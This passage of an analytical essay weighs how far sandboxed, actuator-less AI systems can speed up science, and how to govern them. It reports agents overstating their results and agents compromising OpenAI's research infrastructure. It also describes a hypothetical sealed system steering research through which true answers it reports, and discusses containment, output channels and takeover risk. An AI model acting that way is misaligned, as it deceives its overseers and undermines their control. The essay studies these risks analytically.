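Duraisamy guesses that *f* is about 90% in pure mathematics, where experiments need few resources and a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds, but 30% in commercial aviation, because people still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and persuade regulators.

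For software, the Bun port gives a rough estimate. Writing it took 11 days instead of an estimated year, which is about 33 times faster, but at least ten weeks of repairs followed. If a port written by hand would also have needed ten weeks of repairs, writing would have taken 365 of 435 days, or 84% of the time, and the whole job went about 5.4 times faster. The repairs were still unfinished after ten weeks, so writing's true share is probably lower.

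Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The estimate weights tasks by the time they would take a human, as the formula requires, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It also understates *f*, because Claude speeds up tasks that it does not lead. The research group Epoch AI has split AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Those ratings would give a better estimate if somebody also recorded how many hours each task takes.

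To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop: two for reading and design, two for laboratory tests, and eight for trials and approval. A system without actuators can do only the reading and design, so *f* is 17%.

| Field | Rough share *f* | Greatest possible speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 90% | 10 | Duraisamy's guess |
| Porting software | 84% | 6.2 | One project, with an assumed repair time |
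| AI research | 26% | 1.4 | Anthropic's estimate of the work Claude leads |
| Drug development | 17% | 1.2 | Assumed timetable |

The order of the fields is more reliable than the numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, least. The limit for mathematics is the highest and depends most on the assumed share. It would fall from 10 to 5 if the share were 80%, and rise to 20 if the share were 95%.

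### Measurements from the AI companies

AI research has the most detailed measurements, because AI companies can count what their own staff do. Their agents have access to large computing clusters, so the same models would probably achieve less in an isolated sandbox.

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success ranged from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so better delegation could explain part of the rise.

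Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and the researcher does it by hand whenever the agent fails. The time saved depends on the agent's success rate, but also heavily on how long the researcher spends briefing it and checking its work.

| Agent's success rate | Speed-up with 20 minutes of briefing and checking | Speed-up with an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 0.9 (slower than working alone) |
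| 46% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 79% | 3.1 | 1.8 |

This slightly understates how useful the agents are, because a researcher can often rescue a failing task with a short correction. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If the remaining 60% of a team could do as much with agents as the whole team could without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

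METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the rate of progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and found that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would be a speed-up of around 1.7 times. Outsiders can't fully check this guess because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative.

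Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Eight times the code and about twice the progress fit the formula if writing code was a little over half of the work. The fit may be a coincidence, because more code is not always more useful work and the company's computing power has also changed.

Google DeepMind's evidence is harder to interpret. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind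 chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

AI's contribution may have grown in those few weeks, when the company released three more Gemini 4 models, but a company can release models more often without making each one better. The October report was based on an index of capability, so it deserves more weight until the company publishes a newer figure.

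Agents have done worst at finding new ideas. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

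*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result from two case studies. Agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors then graded the outcome. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. AI researchers interviewed two years earlier for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had predicted this pattern, saying that engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

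People's advantage over AI in coming up with research ideas may be shrinking. When asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's researchers credited people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

### Reading, judging and choosing questions

As AI takes over more of the coding and calculation, researchers spend a growing share of their time on the tasks AI does worst. OpenAI expects these tasks and computing power to become the main bottlenecks. In August, high-level planning still made up very little of its agents' output, and people decided which ideas and results to pursue.

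Suppose a system answers a question in five minutes, and a researcher then needs two hours to understand the answer and think of the next question. The system is idle 96% of the time. Making it ten times faster would save four and a half minutes out of every 125. The researcher could keep it busier by asking several questions at once, but would still have to read all the answers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the same problem on a larger scale. If technology advanced ten times as fast while people stayed the same, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and would be under more pressure to decide quickly.

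Scientific publishing already has too few people to read what is submitted. On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it described the cap as a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that the total still rose in October, to 42,152. The cap allows each person 24 papers a year, so it restrains only the most prolific submitters. At five minutes per paper, moderating October's submissions would have taken about 3,500 hours, a month's full-time work for some 22 people, and judging whether the papers are correct would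 take far longer.

More results can leave readers worse off. Suppose a researcher has time to read ten papers a month and picks them at random from 100, five of which are valuable. On average, the researcher finds a valuable one every two months. If AI raises the total to 1,000 and 50 are valuable, the rate stays the same. If only 20 of the 1,000 are valuable, the researcher finds one every five months, even though there are four times as many valuable papers as before.

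Sorting the results well solves much of this problem. A proof checker can discard invalid proofs before anyone reads them, but it can't identify which theorems matter. An AI that ranked the theorems would again be choosing what people see.

AI also gives people some of their time back. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to their agents, and one team stopped the sessions and spent the time improving its systems.

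### What withholding actuators costs

A bounded system may have to work without browsing the internet, ordering materials or running experiments. Browsing is probably the easiest to give up, because operators can copy papers, data and software packages into the sandbox. The system then lacks anything released after the last update and anything nobody thought to copy. Losing the ability to order materials also matters little in most laboratories, because a person can place an order in minutes and delivery takes as long either way.

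Waiting for people adds a lot of time when a job has many small steps. An experiment with 100 steps of six minutes each takes ten hours if the system can run it alone. If the system must wait an hour for approval before every step, the experiment takes 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks. Approving ten steps at a time cuts this to 20 hours, but the approver has to foresee what might go wrong over ten steps instead of one.

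In software and AI research, the experiments are programs, which can run inside the sandbox if it has enough computing power. OpenAI's September report describes how tighter limits affected its own research. On 20 July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. In August the company added rules that applied only to its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but researchers moved most of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The limits therefore left few processors idle, though these figures don't measure how much useful research the company lost.

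In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" by keeping AI a tool and doing without the most powerful systems. He argues that the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, so it can give them better tools instead of replacing them. He accepts that cures will take longer to arrive and considers this a real loss. But his tools include some systems that act on their own within guaranteed limits, so his argument does not show that a system with no actuators would be nearly as good.

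MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a much larger speed-up from AI that can substitute for human researchers, with a century of technological progress in less than ten years. By the formula, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do at least 90% of the work, which in most technologies would have to include building and testing things. If their forecast is right, limiting the speed-up to two- or threefold would lose most of the value.

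How much time the bound loses depends on what work remains after the thinking is done. In the twelve-year drug project, a system without actuators saves at most two years, and one that also runs the laboratory saves at most four, because neither can speed up the trials. The bound therefore gives up half of the possible saving, and the drug arrives after ten years instead of eight. If the drug would save 50,000 lives a year, that delay would mean 100,000 more deaths.

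New materials don't need clinical trials, so limiting an AI system to design could lose nearly all of the possible speedup. Suppose a material takes one year to design and four years of laboratory work. A system that did only the design would make the project at most 1.25 times faster. A system that also did the laboratory work, ten times faster than people, could finish in about five months, making the whole project about twelve times faster.

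Aguirre argues that people can wait despite losses of this kind. They can connect the laboratory once they know how to do it safely, and most of them will still benefit, but they may be unable to undo a disaster caused by connecting it too early.

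## Harm that travels through the results

An AI system with no connection to a laboratory can still contribute to a disaster, because people act on its results. A sealed prover might find a flaw in the encryption that banks use, even if its sandbox, proof checker and narrow output channel all worked as intended.

Results can cause harm even when they are all correct. A result may be dangerous in itself, or it may help developers build more powerful systems that are not bounded. A system with mistaken aims could also choose, from many correct results, the ones that lead people towards its own ends.

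### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so programmers have to replace the affected methods rather than repair them. The replacements are the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist future quantum computers.

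The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects US government networks, had urged operators of the most sensitive networks to switch to the new standards faster.

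Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new, valid and about algorithms "currently in use". Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, which would remain "the domain of national security".

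Outsiders can only guess which algorithms are affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. These curves are a very common basis for encryption and digital signatures. Valsorda also concluded that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA credited AI companies and mentioned no progress in building quantum computers.

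An invented example shows how such a weakness could be serious without threatening most people. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of 2²⁵⁶. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to break one key. If a new method needed only the cube root, about 2⁸⁵ steps, the same computer would take about 18 months. A government might pay for that to read an important rival's messages, but a thief would not do it to empty a bank account.

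Cryptographers also design algorithms with a safety margin against unexpected advances. Schneier (2026) points out in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that even a result that astonishes the field may be far from breaking real traffic. But that margin may be shrinking. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, without naming sources, that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

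The public learned hardly more from all this than it would have from a one-bit prover, namely that some encryption now in use is weaker than people had thought. The effects were still large. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin plunged and the shares of cybersecurity companies soared. According to a report that Tsai quotes, the owners of four wallets untouched since bitcoin's first year moved 50 bitcoins apiece to safer addresses within hours of the NSA's warning. Anthropic and OpenAI had been several years away from switching their own systems, and they moved the switch up to the first half of 2027.

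A narrow output channel therefore limits how much a system can tell people, but not how much depends on what it tells them. A proof checker doesn't help with this kind of harm either, because it filters out faulty attacks and certifies the working ones.

A dangerous result may also come from a question with no obvious connection to security. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture about how quickly any computer could solve certain logic puzzles. OpenAI refuted it in 2026, and researchers then used the refutation to find somewhat faster attacks on structured lattices. These are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions, and several of the post-quantum standards rely on them. The attacks have not broken those standards. An operator who submitted the hypothesis to a prover might never have thought about encryption.

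### Biological designs

A biological design model proposes sequences of DNA or protein but cannot make them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one that generated a substantially modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. In an earlier demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a tool for designing less toxic molecules and used it to design more toxic ones. A tool's good purpose is therefore little protection against misuse, because a model that predicts which molecules are poisonous is useful to both drug companies and poisoners.

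Somebody still has to turn the design into a real virus or toxin. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how much AI helps beginners with such laboratory work. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All had a fully equipped laboratory and the internet, and about half also had the leading chatbots, with the safety filters turned off.

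Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The chatbots seemed to help people get started. Their users got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But the chatbots often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

The trial is good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 did not give most beginners a virologist's skills. It is much weaker evidence that chatbots made no difference, because so few people finished. Even if ten people with chatbots had finished and only five without, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are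 also more than a year old, and later ones may make fewer mistakes with sequences.

The trial also didn't test design models or experienced biologists. An expert who already knows how to grow a virus may lack only the design, which a bounded system could supply. Direct evidence will be hard to get, because laws and treaties restrict experiments on whether AI-designed toxins work.

Using a result to cause harm takes more work in biology than in cryptography. Once an expert has turned an attack on a cipher into software, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. A biological design requires materials and skilled people each time it is made. Automated laboratories could reduce the need for skill, so their operators have to check what the laboratories make.

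### Results that help build unbounded systems

A prover might find a way to multiply matrices in fewer steps, a sandboxed programmer might speed up the code that trains neural networks, and a simulator might help engineers design a better chip. Developers could combine these results to train a stronger, unbounded model for the same money. They could then use it to find further improvements, or connect it to the internet and let it act freely, even though the systems that contributed to it were all bounded.

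Google DeepMind documented a small example in 2025. In its AlphaEvolve system, language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each version. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one important part of the training code for Google's Gemini models 23% faster and cut their total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve used Gemini models, so they helped speed up the training of later ones.

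A saving of 1% is small, but whether such a loop matters depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose that every 1% improvement in AI lets developers find a further *r*%. An initial improvement of *g* then adds up to

*g* + *rg* + *r*²*g* + ... = *g* / (1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1.

With *r* = 0.1, an initial 10% becomes about 11%. With *r* = 0.5, it becomes 20%. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and progress keeps building on itself until something else, such as a shortage of chips, slows it down. We can't calculate *r* from AlphaEvolve's saving, because nobody measured how much the saving in training improved the next round of discoveries. The estimates that AI has sped up research at AI companies by around 1.7 times are more worrying, but they mostly concern agents with access to large computing clusters.

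A developer that wanted to avoid contributing to this loop would have trouble deciding what to withhold. Weather and protein models also multiply matrices, so a faster method would help them. But once the developer published it, any company could use it to train an unrestricted agent.

### Steering by choice of answers

Suppose a sealed system searches for new battery materials and finds 100 that would work, but can report only ten. It could choose those ten in about 17 trillion ways, enough to encode about 44 bits. If more computing power would help it achieve some aim of its own, it could report the ten that would most help data centres and leave out those better suited to cars. Every material would perform as predicted, so testing them would reveal nothing wrong.

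The same thing could happen with designs. If thousands of programs or circuits meet a specification, the system can submit one that also makes later systems harder to monitor. A wider output channel gives it more to choose from, but the number of bits is a poor measure of the danger, because one bit that decides whether a government funds a line of research could matter more than all 44 bits about batteries.

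A system could deliberately steer people only if it could predict what they would do with its results. A general model might be able to do this, but a model trained only on crystals could not.

AI systems already steer some research without having any aims. After AlphaFold2's release, basic research moved towards newly predicted proteins because the predictions were available. In late 2026, mathematicians were reading papers about the problems that OpenAI's model had solved, which were not necessarily the ones they most wanted answered.

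Deliberate steering of a whole field is still a hypothesis. The evidence of models misleading people is mostly about particular tasks, such as the agents in Epoch AI's test overstating their results. That is very different from choosing among true answers over many jobs to change the course of research. The hypothesis is also hard to test. If half of the 100 materials suited data centres, ten picked at random would all suit them only about once in 1,700 tries, so a model's selection of ten that all did would look suspicious. But the operators would need to see all 100 and have that pattern in mind beforehand, because people can find some pattern in almost any selection if they look for long enough.

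### Controls on questions and results

People can choose a system's questions in advance, review its results, restrict their publication or exclude whole fields. How well each measure works depends on the kind of harm.

| Measure | Dangerous correct results | Faster development of unbounded AI | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose questions in advance | Helps if people can foresee what an answer would make possible | Helps if they avoid questions about chips and training | Helps most, since the system can do little except refuse |
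| Review results before release | Helps if experts can recognise the danger | Helps little, because a faster method looks like good news | Cannot reveal what the system left out |
| Delay or restrict publication | Gives defenders time | Slows competitors but not the developer | Does not protect the people who still see the results |
| Exclude certain fields | Prevents some attacks, and some defences too | Would have to cover much of mathematics and programming | Helps if the system never learns about people |

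Choosing the questions would not have prevented the December findings, because the companies were deliberately testing what their models could do to encryption. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Fixed questions are much more effective against steering, but they stop the system from suggesting something nobody had thought to ask, which is one of the main benefits of a research system. Operators could instead ask for every design that passes and pick one at random. This works only if the list is complete, because a system that chooses which designs to include can fill the list with bad ones.

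Anthropic's other cryptography results in 2026 show how review can work. In July the company published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected a system in use. In November Anthropic's models found a quantum attack on structured lattices, separate from the weaknesses the company announced with OpenAI. This result was more sensitive because people were about to rely on those lattices, and Anthropic showed it to outside cryptographers two weeks before publishing.

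Several of those cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which formed that month amid rumours that AI had broken encryption. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that there was then no public evidence of a practical break. The reviewers had to work out whether an attack that looked alarming in theory was also dangerous in practice. For a lattice problem of size *n* and a fixed number of components, the number of steps in the new attack is about *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. With *n* = 256, as in the standards, a multiple of 1 gives 2⁶⁴ steps, which a large cluster of computers could manage, but a multiple of 16 gives 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations,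 even against the weakest versions of the standards.

The group therefore recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption. It expected somebody to improve the attack soon, so a result that reviewers rightly call harmless may later become harmful. The reviewers also used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it would need. If only AI systems can judge other AI systems' results quickly enough, reviewers will depend on the kind of system they are supposed to check.

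Withholding a result gives organisations time to respond, but perhaps not enough. Britain's timetable, which the discovery has not changed, gives them until the end of 2030 to switch their highest-priority systems to post-quantum encryption, though Whitehouse says it already protects about 70% of the country's internet traffic. Suppose ten other research groups each have an independent 10% chance per year of finding the same weakness. The chance that none has found it is 35% after one year but less than 2% after four. The NSA also says foreign governments are already recording messages in the hope of decrypting them later, and delay can't protect the messages they already have.

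Secrecy causes other problems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes how, without published details, people spread rumours that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Independent experts cannot check a finding they have not seen. The NSA could also use a weakness against other countries before everyone has replaced the encryption, which gives it a reason to keep the details secret for longer than defenders would like.

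The NSA has reportedly gone further and asked companies to pause AI cryptography research. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so, but VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all three did. The NSA is also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see important findings first. The last US attempt to control encryption this strictly, in the 1990s, failed.

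Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but not slower research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause also prevents useful results. Some of Anthropic's other lattice findings strengthened the case for encryption based on unstructured lattices, which may be a safer alternative if attacks on the structured kind improve. But Goldwasser's argument is weaker where only a few companies have models strong enough to make the discovery and a thief could copy their work. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China might do that.

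Biology has the same problem with boundaries. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a later study in which researchers got around this by training the model further on 110 such viruses. In other experiments, filtered language models resisted long retraining. Evo 2 may have been less resistant because it had already learned a lot about viruses from those that infect other species. One developer's restraint also has a limited effect, since an earlier survey counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries.

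## Whether developers would stay within the limits

A developer who keeps a system bounded gives up whatever the system could earn by acting, and competitors may not do the same. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that this makes bounded systems unstable. Gwern starts from Karnofsky's "tool", which calculates and leaves the acting to people, and gives two reasons to expect agents to replace it.

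One reason developers might not stay within the limits is economic. People use a route planner because they want to get somewhere, and a self-driving car takes them there. People also limit how fast a system can work, as Amdahl's law predicts, and may eventually make its results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

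Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. Suppose a system must find the melting point of a new alloy to within one degree, somewhere in a range of 1,000 degrees. Each test shows only whether the alloy melts at one temperature. If the system tests temperatures at random, it needs roughly a thousand tests. If it chooses each temperature itself, it can halve the range every time and needs only ten, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An AI can make similar choices about which data to train on and how long to work on a problem. An agent can also decide not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

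However, much of this learning can happen inside a sealed computer. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It learned to play like a professional from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself, and none of those moves affected anything outside the computer. A prover that tries proofs on a checker learns in the same way. The argument is therefore strong against systems that learn only from fixed data, but weaker against sandboxes. It is strong again in fields such as chemistry, where no simulation is good enough and the system has to learn from real experiments.

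*Tools want to become agents* adds that an AI's own advice could lead people to remove its limits. In its example, someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses its owner's money, energy and influence. The AI may be the owner's most effective resource, so the best plan may be to let it act. A system that only proves given theorems or predicts protein shapes would never be asked such a question.

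### Which limits lasted in 2026

How people used AI in software and laboratories mostly supports Gwern's argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies make AI systems into agents because it is good business and their users want it. The agents that rewrote Bun had a network connection. In the protein experiment at Ginkgo, staff gave GPT-5 internet access partway through, although it could already design experiments offline.

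When one system is limited, the work can also move to a system without that limit, as happened when OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August. But OpenAI did impose the restrictions, so a company will sometimes accept a disadvantage after something goes wrong.

In other fields, bounded systems are still normal. A weather service has no use for an AI that acts, because people can do little about a storm except prepare for it. Biologists can get a protein's shape from AlphaFold without giving it control of anything. In mathematics, a proof checker makes the output more valuable, so people have a reason to keep the checker even if they aren't worried about safety. In medicine, by contrast, a company might well profit from skipping the trials, but the law forbids it. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow or stop the adoption of agents.

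These cases are encouraging, but the developers gave up little in most of them. So these cases are weak evidence that a company would voluntarily keep to a limit that put it far behind its competitors.

### Relevant limited AI and pivotal acts

Even a developer that always stays within the limits controls only its own systems. The entry *Relevant limited AI* describes the open problem of finding an AI that is limited enough to be much safer but can still do something that prevents a catastrophe. The one-bit prover seems to meet only the first condition. It has no obvious use that would stop somebody from building another kind of AI, and humanity has no way to agree indefinitely to build only provers.

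The entry suggests looking for a better candidate among three kinds of task: those with a result that people can specify with unusual precision, those that a known algorithm could do without improving itself, and those that leave the AI so few options that people could consider them all. In each case, success would also have to change the larger situation.

Yudkowsky calls an action that decisively changes the situation a "pivotal act". In discussions of AI risk, the term usually means something that prevents anyone from building a catastrophic AI, at least until people know how to build a safe one. Disabling the chips that every other developer needs is a common example.

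A bounded system could not stop every other developer directly. It could give people a design or discovery to use for that purpose, but the decisive effect would then be indirect, and the system's limits do not confine indirect effects. A result powerful enough to stop every other developer would also be very dangerous in the wrong hands. The limits therefore protect people less as the system's results become more useful for this purpose.

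One reply is that many modest gains could add up without any pivotal act. For example, Keep The Future Human suggests that AI tools could help rewrite existing software in a form that people can prove secure, prove that a system's off switch works, and help large groups of people find agreement.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone builds a catastrophic AI, and ten independent improvements each reduce the remaining risk by a tenth. The yearly risk would then fall to about 3.5%.

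| Period | Chance of avoiding catastrophe without the improvements | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 35% | 70% |
| 50 years | 0.5% | 17% |

The improvements help a great deal over ten years, but mainly by giving people more time. Over fifty years, a catastrophe is still likely unless people use that time to bring the yearly risk close to zero.

Better ways to verify an agreement might help keep developers within the limits. Inspectors would like AI chips to have built-in mechanisms that report how people use them, and one estimate is that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. A sandboxed programmer and a theorem prover would suit parts of this work, such as writing the software and proving that it meets a specification. These systems would not stop anyone from building an unlimited AI by themselves, but they could make it easier for governments to prevent it.

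### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre would regulate AI systems according to three properties:

- Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it able to.
- Generality is strong if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is strong if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

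Aguirre thinks most of the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. His proposal has five tiers, and the last depends on computing power, measured in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers that can have a fractional part.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
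| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

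An international agreement could lift the prohibition in the last tier. Developers would also have to report the computation used for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The cap on use equals about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips generating one system's output.

RT-3 requires guarantees that nobody can currently give, which makes it nearly a ban. Developers would also be liable for any harm an RT-3 system caused, even if they were not at fault. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive, small or provably safe.

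AlphaFold would be in RT-1 because it is strong only in intelligence. Aguirre would put some specialists higher, such as an expert virology model, even if they were narrow and passive. The general models that proved theorems in 2026 are strong in at least generality and intelligence, which would put them in RT-2 if they lacked autonomy. But autonomy includes what somebody could easily make a system do, and people already connect these models to tools. Such a model would therefore be in RT-3 even behind a proof checker, just as it would be with an internet connection.

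Aguirre's way of counting computation would also affect narrow models that developers make from general ones. If a small prover learned by imitating a large model, its total would include the computation used to train the large model, so the prover could exceed the cap even if its own training took very little.

These rules would leave a large industry in place, but Aguirre acknowledges that the boundary would be hard to maintain. Making a system much stronger in one of the three properties tends to strengthen the others, and it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent.

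### The draft international agreement

Members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team have drafted a much stricter rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Its premise, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. The treaty sets these limits:

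| Computing used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer hands over all code and data beforehand, US and Chinese inspectors approve the run in writing, and only listed techniques are allowed |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

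The ban on new training starts at a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times as much computing as the treaty would allow. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so using unmonitored chips to break the training ban would be impractical.

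The treaty's technical body could approve exceptions for narrower uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for other activities that its director considers safe, though either the United States or China could veto them. An exception could allow supervised training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or make approval the default for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. People could also keep using existing AI models on monitored chips.

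Limits on training would not be enough by themselves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the treaty, cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. After five years at that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training methods that avoid monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. It would permit and encourage research on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it did not advance general abilities.

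These research rules are unusual because they cover some of a bounded system's indirect effects. Using a simulator to design a faster AI chip would be restricted research, even if the simulator had no actuators and modeled only physics. A prover that found a much cheaper way to train neural networks could cause the same problem, and its operators might not foresee it. But simulations of batteries or proteins could continue as before.

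The treaty makes no similar allowance for a narrow interface. It limits a general model's training, which happens before anyone decides whether the finished model will only submit proofs or will have unrestricted internet access. A developer could ask for an exception, but the inspectors would have to believe the interface would stay in place.

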